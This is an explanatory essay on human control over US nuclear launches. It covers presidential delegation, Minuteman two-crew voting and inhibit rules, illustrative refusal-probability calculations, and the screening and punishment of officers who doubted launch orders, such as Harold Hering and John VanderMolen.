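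Truman's control was assertive, while his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, delegated much more. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower suggested to his advisers that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would surely use every weapon he had. That April he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders order nuclear use after a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to do so.

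Letting commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority was the opposite of giving them a veto, because each of them might start a war by mistake. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president.

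Delegation gave these commanders some power to hold back, since officers with permission to fire may decide not to. But another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance and in force from 1957 to 1968, seems to have left less room for judgement. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, these orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if China had done nothing.

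In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he agreed that commanders would now answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. Later presidents withdrew more of the advance authority, and Knight-Boyle believes the last of it ended in 1992, when the NORAD commander lost his permission to use small nuclear weapons in air defence. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told her that people had gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also reduced how much presidents had to delegate to be sure of a response.

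Assertive control can create what Feaver calls a "paradox of control", in which superiors impose restrictions so cumbersome that their subordinates find ways around them. The superiors may not know about these workarounds or fully understand them, so a leader could believe that he had tight control of the weapons when he did not.

Neither kind of control is meant to let an officer refuse a lawful order. A lock can stop a colonel from using a weapon without permission, but it does not help one who has permission and thinks the order is a terrible mistake.

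### Questions instead of a veto

Kehler told the Senate that the military "does not blindly follow orders". A nuclear order must be legal, which means the strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose.

Kehler told Knight-Boyle what he would have done if a president had called without warning to ask for a strike. He would first have asked his own operations centre what was going on and why the president was waking him. Then he would have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. If not, he would have paused and made sure he and others discussed the matter with the president. He wanted what he called an "entering argument", a clear reason to discuss nuclear weapons at all. If there was one, he said, "we have ways to make that happen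 for the president".

Kehler probably had several reasons for describing questions rather than a veto. An officer has no right to refuse a lawful order because he thinks it unwise, and doing so would replace an elected leader's judgement with his own. Announcing that generals might veto a launch would also encourage an enemy to count on it. Questions avoid most of these problems but still take time and bring more people into the conversation.

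At the hearing, Kehler warned that changes or conflicting signals could affect deterrence and the confidence of people in the nuclear forces. The Cipher Brief quotes him as saying, "When we come up with fixes, we create other problems." The other two witnesses were also wary. Reif (2017) reports in *Senate Examines Launch Authority* that all three told the committee the system already had layers of safeguards and reviews.

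An officer's questions would be less useful in a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he does not worry much about a president who suddenly goes mad, but said there is little protection against one who is "erratic in a war".

In a war, most of Kehler's questions have ready answers, because the circumstances are already extreme and it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful. Weaver, for example, said he would consider a strike proportionate if it killed seven million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans. Somebody would have to show that the strike would save them, but the officers in the chain of command, who are not lawyers, would make the final judgement.

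A determined president could also answer every question and repeat the order. Kehler could not imagine senior officers saying "You got it, boss" to an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible. If the order was lawful but reckless, their questions might delay it or change the president's mind, but if the president persisted, they would be expected to carry it out.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

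In 1974, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and sleeping badly as the Watergate scandal ended his presidency. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was reportedly worried enough to add an extra check, telling military commanders not to act on White House orders, particularly nuclear ones, unless he or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had approved them.

Schlesinger's own accounts are hard to reconcile. Davis notes that Schlesinger confirmed the story years later, but said in an oral history interview that he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command from "hotheaded free-lancers" in the White House. Davis suspects Schlesinger was being careful in the interview because he understood the constitutional limits of his authority. Schlesinger may also have expected any dangerous order to come through one of Nixon's aides, and he could properly have questioned an order that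 came that way.

At the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was concerned about the president's behaviour, especially after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if they received a nuclear order from the president, and he assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack.

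Milley's request was milder than Schlesinger's reported instruction because a phone call would not have given him a veto. But the objection from civilian control applies more strongly to Milley, because he was a serving general and Schlesinger was a civilian. As chairman, Milley advised the president and did not command the nuclear forces.

Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow either man's instructions, and that both men might have been unable to stop an order even if they had heard about it. No order came, so nobody had to choose between the president and the person trying to restrain him. She quotes the security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who call a solution that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable" and bad for the constitution.

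A secret arrangement of this kind does little harm to deterrence, because an enemy cannot count on a check he does not know about. But Congress and the courts cannot review it either, and an officer who obeyed it might later have to explain why he had listened to the wrong person. These episodes are evidence that senior officials did not always trust the existing safeguards, and a reason to consider an open legal rule instead, such as one requiring a second approver.

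### Whether the incentives are irresistible

The United States has kept people in its launch sequence, which suggests that deterrence does not simply reward removing them. Feaver told the Senate that eliminating them had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of leaders had understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme". He said that people introduce risks but also give the system a chance to reduce them. The Cold War gave American presidents a reason to delegate authority, and they did, but they took it back before the Cold War ended.

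Leaders also have a selfish reason not to automate the decision. A machine that cannot back down takes away the leader's freedom as well as his officers', and he would have to live with its mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. They also accept that the MPs' answers suggest the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited", because the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible.

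These arguments support keeping the leader's veto much better than they support keeping anyone else's. A president gains control both by withdrawing advance authority from his commanders and by making sure that no subordinate can block his orders. The United States has done both. Fewer Americans can now start a nuclear war on their own, but nobody has a formal right to stop the president from starting one.

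The pressure to automate is probably strongest in countries that fear losing their leaders and most of their weapons in a first strike. They cannot rely on submarines to survive the attack and may have only minutes to respond. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that even the United States needs its own Dead Hand, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to retaliate. Their argument is weaker for a country whose submarines can survive an attack and fire days later. Wellerstein finds the argument about speed harder to dismiss for India and Pakistan.

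## How launch crews vote, and how a refusal is outvoted

Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the US nuclear force, has five underground launch control centres with two officers on duty in each. The missiles fire if any two of the five crews vote to launch. One crew therefore cannot launch them alone, and if it refuses an order, any two of the other four can still carry it out.

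On a missile submarine, one person's refusal could matter much more, because a launch reportedly needs four people and nobody on another boat can stand in for them.

### From the message to the launch vote

Much of what is public about the Minuteman procedure comes from *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an appendix to a history of the missile that relies mainly on Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force sergeant. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the sequence at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre, and an Air Force public affairs writer, Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, describes the current one. Together they give roughly these steps:

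1. The crew receives the order by voice or as text. Each type of message has a fixed format, so the officers can tell if a part is missing or garbled and get a repeat from another source, such as another crew.
2. They open a small red safe that holds the launch keys and sealed authentication codes. Each officer has put a combination lock on it, so neither can open it alone. They check that the codes in the message match the codes from the safe.
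3. They enter the unlock code that came with the order and send an enable command, which prepares the missiles to accept a launch command. One officer compared this to cocking a pistol.
4. At the time set in the order, they turn their keys together. At Delta One the two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. On current consoles the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which presumably takes four hands. This sends the crew's launch vote to the missiles.
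5. Another launch centre or an aircraft sends the second vote. Gas generators then push open the 80-ton silo doors and the missiles leave.

The two-person rule is meant to stop one person acting alone from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). In effect, it also gives each officer a veto over the crew's own vote, because the crew cannot vote if an officer does not open a lock or turn a key.

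Early reviewers worried that two people in one small room were not independent enough. A committee chaired by James Fletcher recommended in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) a simple barrier to keep the two men from seeing each other during a launch, presumably to make it harder for one to pressure the other. The committee also wanted the Air Force to study how much safety it would gain by adding people, perhaps at other locations, and how officers would react to confinement and repeated false alarms.

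### Stopping another crew's launch

Crews can also cancel a launch that another crew has started by sending an inhibit command. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) normally require at least two launch centres to be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. A crew that sees a launch command but has no authenticated order must start inhibiting immediately, which gives every crew a formal veto over an unauthorised launch. Crews test the inhibit command every day with the real code.

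Crews have no right to inhibit an authorised launch, and other crews can override them if they try. Wiese writes that requiring several votes stops a launch control centre (LCC) from "going rogue", and that the system also helps guarantee a launch by "allowing multiple LCCs to override an LCC that attempts to inhibit an authorized launch". He does not explain how the override works or how many crews it takes, so it is unclear whether three crews that kept inhibiting a launch could block two that kept voting for it.

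Crews that did nothing might fare worse, because of two timers in the 1996 rules. The one-vote timer gives other centres time to notice and inhibit a launch command from a single centre. Its minimum setting was 30 minutes on one version of Minuteman and six hours on another. A lone vote apparently takes effect when the time runs out unless another centre inhibits it, since the timer would be unnecessary if a single vote could never launch a missile.

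The other timer keeps a command aircraft from controlling the missiles. Crews must not let it reach zero without authorisation. If the missiles lose contact with all their launch centres, they accept commands from the aircraft by default. This is useful if the crews are dead, but it also means that crews who walked away from their consoles might be handing control of the missiles to the aircraft. Wiese quotes an officer who says the aircraft could launch the missiles even if every missile officer in the complex were compromised.

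The details may have changed since, because the U.S. Air Force reissued its rules as *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023).

### Counting refusals

Suppose a launch needs *n* people and each of them refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. The launch goes ahead only if everybody acts, so its probability is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Knight-Boyle reports that a submarine launch needs the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If each independently refuses 20% of the time, an invented figure, and nobody can replace them, the launch goes ahead with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The executive officer also helps the captain take the firing key from its safe. If he could not be replaced either, the probability would fall to 33%. If the captain could replace any of the other three officers who refused, the original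 41% would rise.

A Minuteman squadron needs two calculations. A crew votes only if both officers turn their keys, which has probability *p* = (1 − *r*)², or 64% in this example. The chance that at least *k* of *n* crews vote is the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* crews out of *n*. With two votes needed out of five, it is easier to subtract the failures. No crew votes 0.6% of the time (0.36⁵), and exactly one votes 5.4% of the time (5 × 0.64 × 0.36⁴). The launch therefore goes ahead 94% of the time, even though the squadron has ten people who might refuse and the submarine has four.

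The table repeats this calculation for other refusal rates and also gives the chance that one officer's refusal decides the outcome. On the submarine, this happens when the other three are all willing to launch. In the squadron, it happens when the officer's partner is willing and exactly one of the other four crews votes to launch.

| Chance that each officer refuses | Submarine launches | One refusal is decisive on the submarine | Squadron launches | One refusal is decisive in the squadron |
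|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 97% | Over 99.99% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 66% | 73% | 99.4% | 2% |
| 20% | 41% | 51% | 94% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 13% | 37% | 21% |

When refusals are rare, each of the four people on the submarine very nearly has a veto, while a missile officer's refusal would matter about once in 33,000 launches. The difference shrinks as refusals become more common. At a 50% refusal rate, a missile officer's refusal is more likely to matter than a submariner's, because someone else on the submarine has probably already refused.

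Whether refusals block the ground votes depends on which crews the officers belong to, as well as on how many refuse. Four refusals from four different crews block the votes because only one crew can then vote, but six refusals from just three crews do not, because two crews still can. Knight-Boyle writes that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, but that is true only if the six make up three whole crews. Just 10 of the 210 ways to choose six officers out of ten meet that condition, so six refusals scattered at random would block the ground votes 95% of the time.

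These figures assume that no aircraft votes and that no lone vote takes effect after a delay. If an aircraft reliably supplied one vote, a single ground crew would be enough, and at a 20% refusal rate the launch would go ahead 99.4% of the time.

They also depend on officers deciding independently, which is unlikely when officers have the same training and receive the same order. Suppose instead that half of all orders look plausible and nobody refuses them, while the other half look suspicious and each officer refuses 40% of them. The average refusal rate is still 20%, but the squadron's chance of launching falls from 94% to 80%, and the submarine's rises from 41% to 56%. For the suspicious orders alone, the squadron would launch 59% of the time. Voting is therefore better at overcoming scattered refusals than refusals by many officers who doubt the same order.

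A squadron would work more like a submarine if damage left it with only one launch centre. In peacetime, the 1996 rules call for removing the launch codes from that centre. In an emergency, they allow codes there but put two crews on duty together, and both must authenticate an order before anyone acts on it. A refusal by one of those four officers could obstruct a launch far more than a refusal by one of the usual ten.

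### Why two votes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar problem in companies and whole economies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) assumes that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and examines how an organisation's structure combines these errors. In a hierarchy, as they define it, a project needs approval at every level, so few bad projects get through but many good ones are rejected. In a polyarchy, any one unit can go ahead with a project, so more good projects get through, along with more bad ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) adds committees and works out how much agreement they should require.

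In these terms, the people needed to launch from a submarine form a hierarchy. A Minuteman squadron is a committee of five that requires only two votes, and each member is itself a hierarchy of two people.

The next table shows the effect of requiring more votes if each officer refuses an authorised order 20% of the time and each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders. Both figures are invented, and the table leaves out aircraft, timers and inhibit commands.

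| Votes needed out of five | Authorised launch goes ahead | Unauthorised launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 94% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 41% | 1 in 200 billion |
| 5 | 11% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring a second vote makes an unauthorised launch 500 times less likely and lowers reliability by about five percentage points. Requiring a third would lower reliability by another 19 points. It would also let three crews block a launch, whereas the present rule requires four. In general, if any *k* of *n* crews can launch, blocking a launch takes *n* − *k* + 1 crews.

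Fear of refusals probably isn't the main reason for requiring only two votes. If officers refused only 1% of the time, requiring a third vote would lower the chance of a launch by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the designers had to expect a Soviet attack to destroy some of the launch centres, and a squadron that needed three votes could not fire after losing three centres without help from an aircraft.

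### Safeguards that fail together

The figures for unauthorised launches are far too good to be true, because they assume that crews go wrong independently. Scott Sagan criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which looks at the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways:

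- Common-mode error is when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A new guard might turn out to be a traitor who can get past all the others, for example.
- Social shirking is when people do less because they expect somebody else to do the job.
- Overcompensation is when people feel safer and take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as more guards joined it, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how common they are. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds other possible harms, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards and other evidence that these occurred at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. But he points out that his arguments and Sagan's only show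 that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a large benefit, and the same is surely true of a second launch vote, even if it is worth much less than the table suggests.

A forged order that passed authentication would probably convince all five missile crews at once, so having five crews would add little protection against it. Crews have also been careless with the two-person rule, which required two people to watch each other whenever they were near the controls. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that crews had slept on duty from the beginning and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

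The 1996 rules allow one officer to sleep, but both must be awake if, for example, the code container is unlocked, a visitor is present or the blast door is open. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force punished two crews in 2013 for leaving the blast door open while one officer slept. The general in charge blamed poor discipline rather than poor training. The crews may also have thought the door hardly mattered because there were guards upstairs and other crews could stop a launch, but this is a guess.

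Shirking could affect refusals in the same way. An officer who doubts an order might turn the key anyway, assuming that someone better placed would already have objected or that the other crews would launch regardless. There has never been a real launch, so there is no evidence of this from one, but the officer would usually be right about the other crews.

### The eight zeros

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until a higher authority releases the code. The enable panel in a Minuteman launch centre now serves much the same purpose. Blair claimed that until 1977 the panel was set to 00000000, which all the crews knew, so they could unlock their missiles without waiting for a higher authority to release a code.

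The Air Force told Congress that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition lists eight zeros as the normal setting, and under its launch checklist, the crew turns the enable switch without entering any other code. The 1978 edition adds a step for entering an unlock code.

According to the official history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) for 1977, SAC wanted to let one officer sleep so that it could manage with fewer crews. To make this safe, it decided to remove the enable code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. The stated aim was to eliminate the centres' "independent launch capability".

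Blair seems to be right on the main point, because SAC could not have removed the code unless the launch centres had it. The dispute over the zeros may be partly about wording. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the equipment may have supplied the real code while the zeros were just a neutral setting. The Air Force's denial could then be literally true, but the crew would still have needed nothing from outside to unlock the missiles.

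Blair also called the 1977 change the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch. That overstates the change if a crew already needed a second vote, as the Park Service's description of Delta One suggests. Still, Fletcher's committee had recommended in 1961 that the missiles stay disabled until an enable order arrived over SAC's alert system, and the Air Force did not make crews depend on an outside code until 1977.

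Submarine missiles got coded locks even later, and Knight-Boyle notes that the Pentagon finished fitting them only in 1997. Until then, some crews that had lost contact with their superiors could technically have fired their missiles, as the crew of B-59 could have fired its torpedo.

These locks stop a crew from launching without permission but don't affect its ability to refuse. They also create a possible veto higher up, since an officer could refuse to send the code. However, several command posts can send it, so that refusal would probably fail too.

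### What a crew can know

Crews could use their votes to stop mistaken launches only if they could tell a mistaken order from a justified one. Sah and Stiglitz's committees work because their members are better than chance at recognising a good project. If crews are equally likely to vote for justified and mistaken orders, changing the number of votes needed changes the chance of both kinds of launch by the same amount. In the example with a 20% refusal rate, a squadron would carry out 94% of orders, whether justified or mistaken.

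The order gives no reason for the attack, but crews have some outside information. They hear a briefing on world events before they drive to the missile field, and launch centres have had television since the mid-1970s and a slow internet connection since the early 2000s. An officer would know about a serious crisis, and might find an order on a quiet day very strange. But a surprise attack would also come on a quiet day, and the officer would have no warning data to show whether the order was a response to one.

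Training discourages this sort of thinking anyway. Crews practise until their responses are automatic, and an old saying among them is that if the cook brings a launch order with lunch and it authenticates, you act on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* says more formally that procedures ensure an order is valid and authentic, and that crews train to respond quickly and accurately. In 1973 Harold Hering, an officer in missile training, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, which these procedures cannot establish.

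There is a good case for keeping crews out of the decision. To judge an order, they would need warning data, intelligence and more time, and sending the data and intelligence to every launch centre would create more opportunities for leaks and deception. Crews would also reach different conclusions. If a third of the squadrons held back, the rest would still fire enough missiles to devastate an enemy, so the refusals would disrupt the attack the president ordered without preventing war.

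Strategic Command treats a failure to act as a reliability problem. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. An officer's refusal would lower this probability just as a broken radio would. The results are classified, and the tests use exercise messages, so they can't show how many officers would refuse a real order.

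## Selection, training and punishment of people who might refuse

Either officer in a Minuteman crew can stop the crew's vote to launch by not turning a key. The US Air Force has kept that rule but tried to prevent refusals long before a real order could arrive. It has asked trainees whether they would launch, drilled them to act quickly and exactly, and removed people who hesitated.

### Major Hering's question

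Harold Hering flew rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, hovering under fire while a crewman went down a cable to fetch a wounded airman. By 1973 the Air Force was moving pilots his age to desk jobs. He wanted to stay on the front line, so he went to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to train as a missile launch officer.

In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Hering says he was satisfied with the checks on launch crews. He began to worry when an instructor discussed pre-emptive strikes, because the course did not cover checks on the person who gives the order. He stayed after class and asked whether there was a safeguard in case the president made a crazy decision. The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

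Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience". He would have to put "blind faith" in one man's judgement, which might depend on the man's health, personality or political interests. About six days before graduation, the Air Force took him off the course.

Hering's superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders. They also said he had no "need to know", a requirement that limits even people with a security clearance to the secrets their jobs require. Hering answered that he did need to know, because he was a human being. According to Radiolab, a military judge offered to tear up the letter and forget the whole thing, but Hering still wanted an answer.

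Major Harold Hering asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and he didn't get an answer. He asked for a transfer, but the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, stopped him flying, barred him permanently from nuclear duty and took away his security clearance. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge. He appealed for two years, according to Ron Rosenbaum's account in Slate, and the Air Force ordered him to retire when the appeals ran out. He became a truck driver and later an addiction counsellor.

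General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, gave the Air Force's side. He said he had read the record thoroughly and found that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his key, but each time only if he thought the order was legal, thought the circumstances required a launch, or was convinced that it was morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that he had never said any such thing.

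Hering's letter gives him some support, since in it he promises to launch and complains about having to. But Dougherty was describing long hearings, and *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) relies on the journal Hering kept at the time, which gives only his side. Hering's later views also make the Air Force's doubts seem more reasonable. When Rosenbaum wrote a book urging anyone with a launch key not to turn it under any circumstances, Hering told him he agreed. "Perhaps," he added, "I was not a good match for duty as a missile launch officer." He said this nearly 40 years later, after the Air Force had ended his career, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done in 1973.

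Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, explained to Radiolab that Hering's question was a problem for deterrence even if he was telling the truth. His instructors could hardly have reassured him truthfully, because the president needed nobody's consent to order a launch.

### The trainee who accepted an invitation

Three years before Hering, a trainee named John VanderMolen raised a different doubt, described in the federal appeals court ruling *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (Bazelon, 1977). He was a young intelligence officer with excellent reports when the Air Force sent him on a missile course in Illinois in March 1970. An instructor told the class that anyone with qualms about nuclear weapons should speak up at once, so that nobody wasted time on the training.

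VanderMolen learned in the same few days that American strategy might involve destroying large population centres and that launch officers would not know their targets. He said he could accept strikes on military targets, but not weapons meant mainly to kill civilians. Some of the officers who counselled him recorded his objection as a broader one, to any use of nuclear weapons. He told them he would keep doing his best but was not certain he could turn the key.

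The training staff treated VanderMolen kindly. The colonel in charge said that leaving the course would not harm his career outside nuclear work, and a faculty board recommended sending him back to intelligence. But within days the Air Force had withheld his promotion to captain. A lieutenant colonel who admitted he had never observed VanderMolen's work gave him a low rating because of his objection. In February 1971 the Air Force gave him an honourable discharge because he had "expressed a doubt as to his ability to execute a missile launch order".

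The court ruled for VanderMolen by two votes to one, because the faculty board had given him no lawyer, no transcript and no chance to call witnesses. It also cited the Air Force's manual, under which disqualification from nuclear duty was not in itself a reason for punishment. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution protected what he had said.

Judge Roger Robb dissented. He thought the exact nature of VanderMolen's doubt was irrelevant, because an officer who chooses which lawful orders to obey has no place in the armed forces. Robb and three other judges wanted the full court to rehear the case and warned that the ruling would subvert discipline.

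Robb was right that VanderMolen could not stay in a missile crew, and even VanderMolen agreed. But the Air Force had invited him to be candid and then ended his career for it, which gave later trainees a good reason to hide their doubts. A trainee with the same doubts who said nothing would have passed. This kind of selection removes people who admit they might refuse, who may not be the people who would actually refuse.

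The Air Force also asked trainees for an explicit commitment. *They did what* (2011), an article in the school newspaper The Kirkwood Call, quotes Steve Jonak, a teacher who had once trained as a missile officer. He remembered watching classified films about the effects of nuclear weapons for two or three days. The instructors then gave him an official form stating that he would launch a nuclear weapon on a valid order from the president. He too left before the end of the course. This is one man's memory, but it fits the other two cases.

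### Certified as reliable

Hering and VanderMolen both lost their places under the Human Reliability Program, the Air Force's screening of people who worked with nuclear weapons. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) describes the program's successor, the Personnel Reliability Program, which covered about 120,000 people across the armed forces in the mid-1980s.

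Candidates went through a background investigation, a review of their medical records and an interview. They had to show that they were physically fit, dependable and emotionally stable, and that they had a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapon duty". Once certified, they had to report anything that might impair their own work or a colleague's. A commander could withdraw the certificate for drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, trouble with the law, aberrant behaviour, or "poor attitude or lack of motivation".

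Commanders had good reason to be strict because, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, some lost their jobs for running the programme badly. An officer could be taken off duty just for grief, debts or taking a strong medicine, but he could return once the problem had passed, and the removal was not supposed to count against him.

From 1975 to 1984 the armed forces withdrew 51,199 certificates, removing just under 5% of the people in the programme each year. Drugs and alcohol accounted for 42% of the withdrawals, and psychological, behavioural or physical traits for another 22%. The remaining 36% or so were for other reasons, including negligence and poor attitude. Most of the people removed were therefore probably unfit to work with nuclear weapons. The number removed for having doubts about launching may have been tiny.

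Abrams worried that the screening was too weak. The medical check might consist of just reading a file, and nobody regularly reviewed members after they joined. John Walker, a navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union for years, held a certificate from this screening.

The case for screening is strong. A disturbed or disloyal officer with a launch key could do far more harm than a conscientious one could prevent, and the two-person rule works only if both people are sound. But a standard like "positive attitude" doesn't separate an unstable officer from one who has thought carefully about the job and has a question. Wellerstein also points out that the programme doesn't cover the person who gives the order, and he knows of no similar test of whether a president is in a fit state of mind.

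### Speed, exactness and Malmstrom

Trainees at Vandenberg went through 25 to 30 simulator sessions, practicing tasks from reporting a fault to launching a squadron. At their first base they did more sessions, then took a test covering every required skill. Bruce Blair told Radiolab that his training had conditioned him "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a midnight message from the Pentagon telling his crew in Montana to get ready to fire. He and his crewmate opened the safe, took out the keys and codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs. They could still have refused a launch order if one had followed, so the episode shows only that two well-drilled officers would prepare a launch without stopping to ask why.

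Some launch officers got around the drill by cheating. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, also in Montana, had been sharing answers to monthly tests on their procedures. Investigators found the cheating by chance while looking into drug use, and eventually implicated about 100 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews.

The pass mark was 90%, and nearly all the crews passed when the Air Force retested them. But commanders had been using the scores to decide whom to promote, so 95% could look like a bad result. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, concluded that the officers had cheated to get 100%, not to pass. Nine commanders lost their posts, the head of the missile wing resigned, and the Air Force made the tests pass or fail.

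The cheating at Malmstrom is hard to reconcile with the view that selection and drill produce obedient officers. The officers involved had all passed the reliability screening, yet they broke a plain rule together. The programme also required them to report one another's lapses, but the cheating was discovered only by accident.

The officers broke the rule to look perfect to their commanders, and refusing a launch order would have done the opposite, so their rule-breaking doesn't show that they would have refused one. If anything, an officer who would hide a wrong answer to protect his promotion seems less likely to tell his commander that an order looks wrong. Nobody has tested this, but it is a good reason to worry about a system that treats every small error as a failure of character.

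### General Xu's refusal

Sometimes an officer refuses a real order and it makes no difference. In May 1989, while students were occupying Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to send his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. He commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units, which was based near the capital.

A recording of Xu's 1990 court martial appeared online in November 2025. In it, he says he thought the protests were a political problem that the leadership should settle by political means. He told his superiors that an officer who carried out the order well might become a hero, but one who did it badly would be a sinner in history. He passed the order on to his headquarters but said he would not lead the operation himself. He said his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

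Another officer took over from Xu, and the 38th Group Army went into Beijing without him. On the night of 3 June its troops shot their way in from the west and killed many civilians along the route. A court sentenced Xu to five years in prison, and the Communist Party expelled him. He died in 2021.

Xu had more power than any missile officer, and he probably understood the order better than most of the men who carried it out, but he could be replaced. An army has a deputy for every commander for the same reason that a missile squadron has five launch centres. Xu's refusal could perhaps have stopped the operation if other commanders had joined him, but the leadership removed him before that could happen, and his prison sentence was a warning to the others.

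### Which refusals people remember

In most of the best-known cases, the refuser succeeded and turned out to be right. This probably makes refusal look more effective, and refusers wiser, than they are.

Suppose that officers refuse 100 orders, that half of the refusals are justified, and that one refusal in ten stops the action, whether or not it is justified. Only five refusals are then both justified and successful. If the public hears about four of those five and four of the other 95, justified and successful refusals will make up half of the famous cases but only 5% of all cases. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in publicity would have a similar effect.

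Mistaken refusals are especially easy to forget. Few people outside military law remember Michael New, an American army medic who refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because he thought the order was illegal. A court martial disagreed and gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and the mission went ahead.

Institutions can also hide cases in which someone prevented a disaster. The silence about B-59 lasted almost 40 years, and Petrov's reprimand gave other officers little reason to come forward. Others may have quietly talked a superior out of something terrible. So the famous cases show that one person can sometimes stop a disaster, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

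Screening also leaves a gap in the evidence. Hering and VanderMolen never served in a launch crew, so nobody can know whether either would have refused an order, or whether refusing would have been right.

### The duty to disobey

American service members must obey lawful orders, and they can face punishment for carrying out plainly criminal ones. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the rulebook of US military justice, tells them to presume an order is lawful and says they disobey it at their own peril. The presumption doesn't cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying orders is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

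There is a wide gap between the orders a soldier must refuse and those he may safely refuse. An order to shoot prisoners is clearly unlawful. If an order's lawfulness is doubtful, he has to choose at once whether to obey, and a military judge decides afterwards whether he was right.

A launch officer is in a worse position to judge an order because he knows neither the target nor the reason for the strike. He has to rely on lawyers and commanders above him to have checked the plans. Wellerstein trusts officers to find a way around an "obviously bonkers" order, but doubts that they would stop one that was properly authenticated and merely ill-advised. He argues that counting on their disobedience means hoping that the system breaks in a convenient way.

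Surveys suggest that most troops know they have a duty to disobey unlawful orders. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled 818 active-duty service members. About four in five recognised this duty, and 9% said they would "obey any order". When asked for examples of orders they would refuse, about a quarter mentioned, without prompting, orders to harm civilians.

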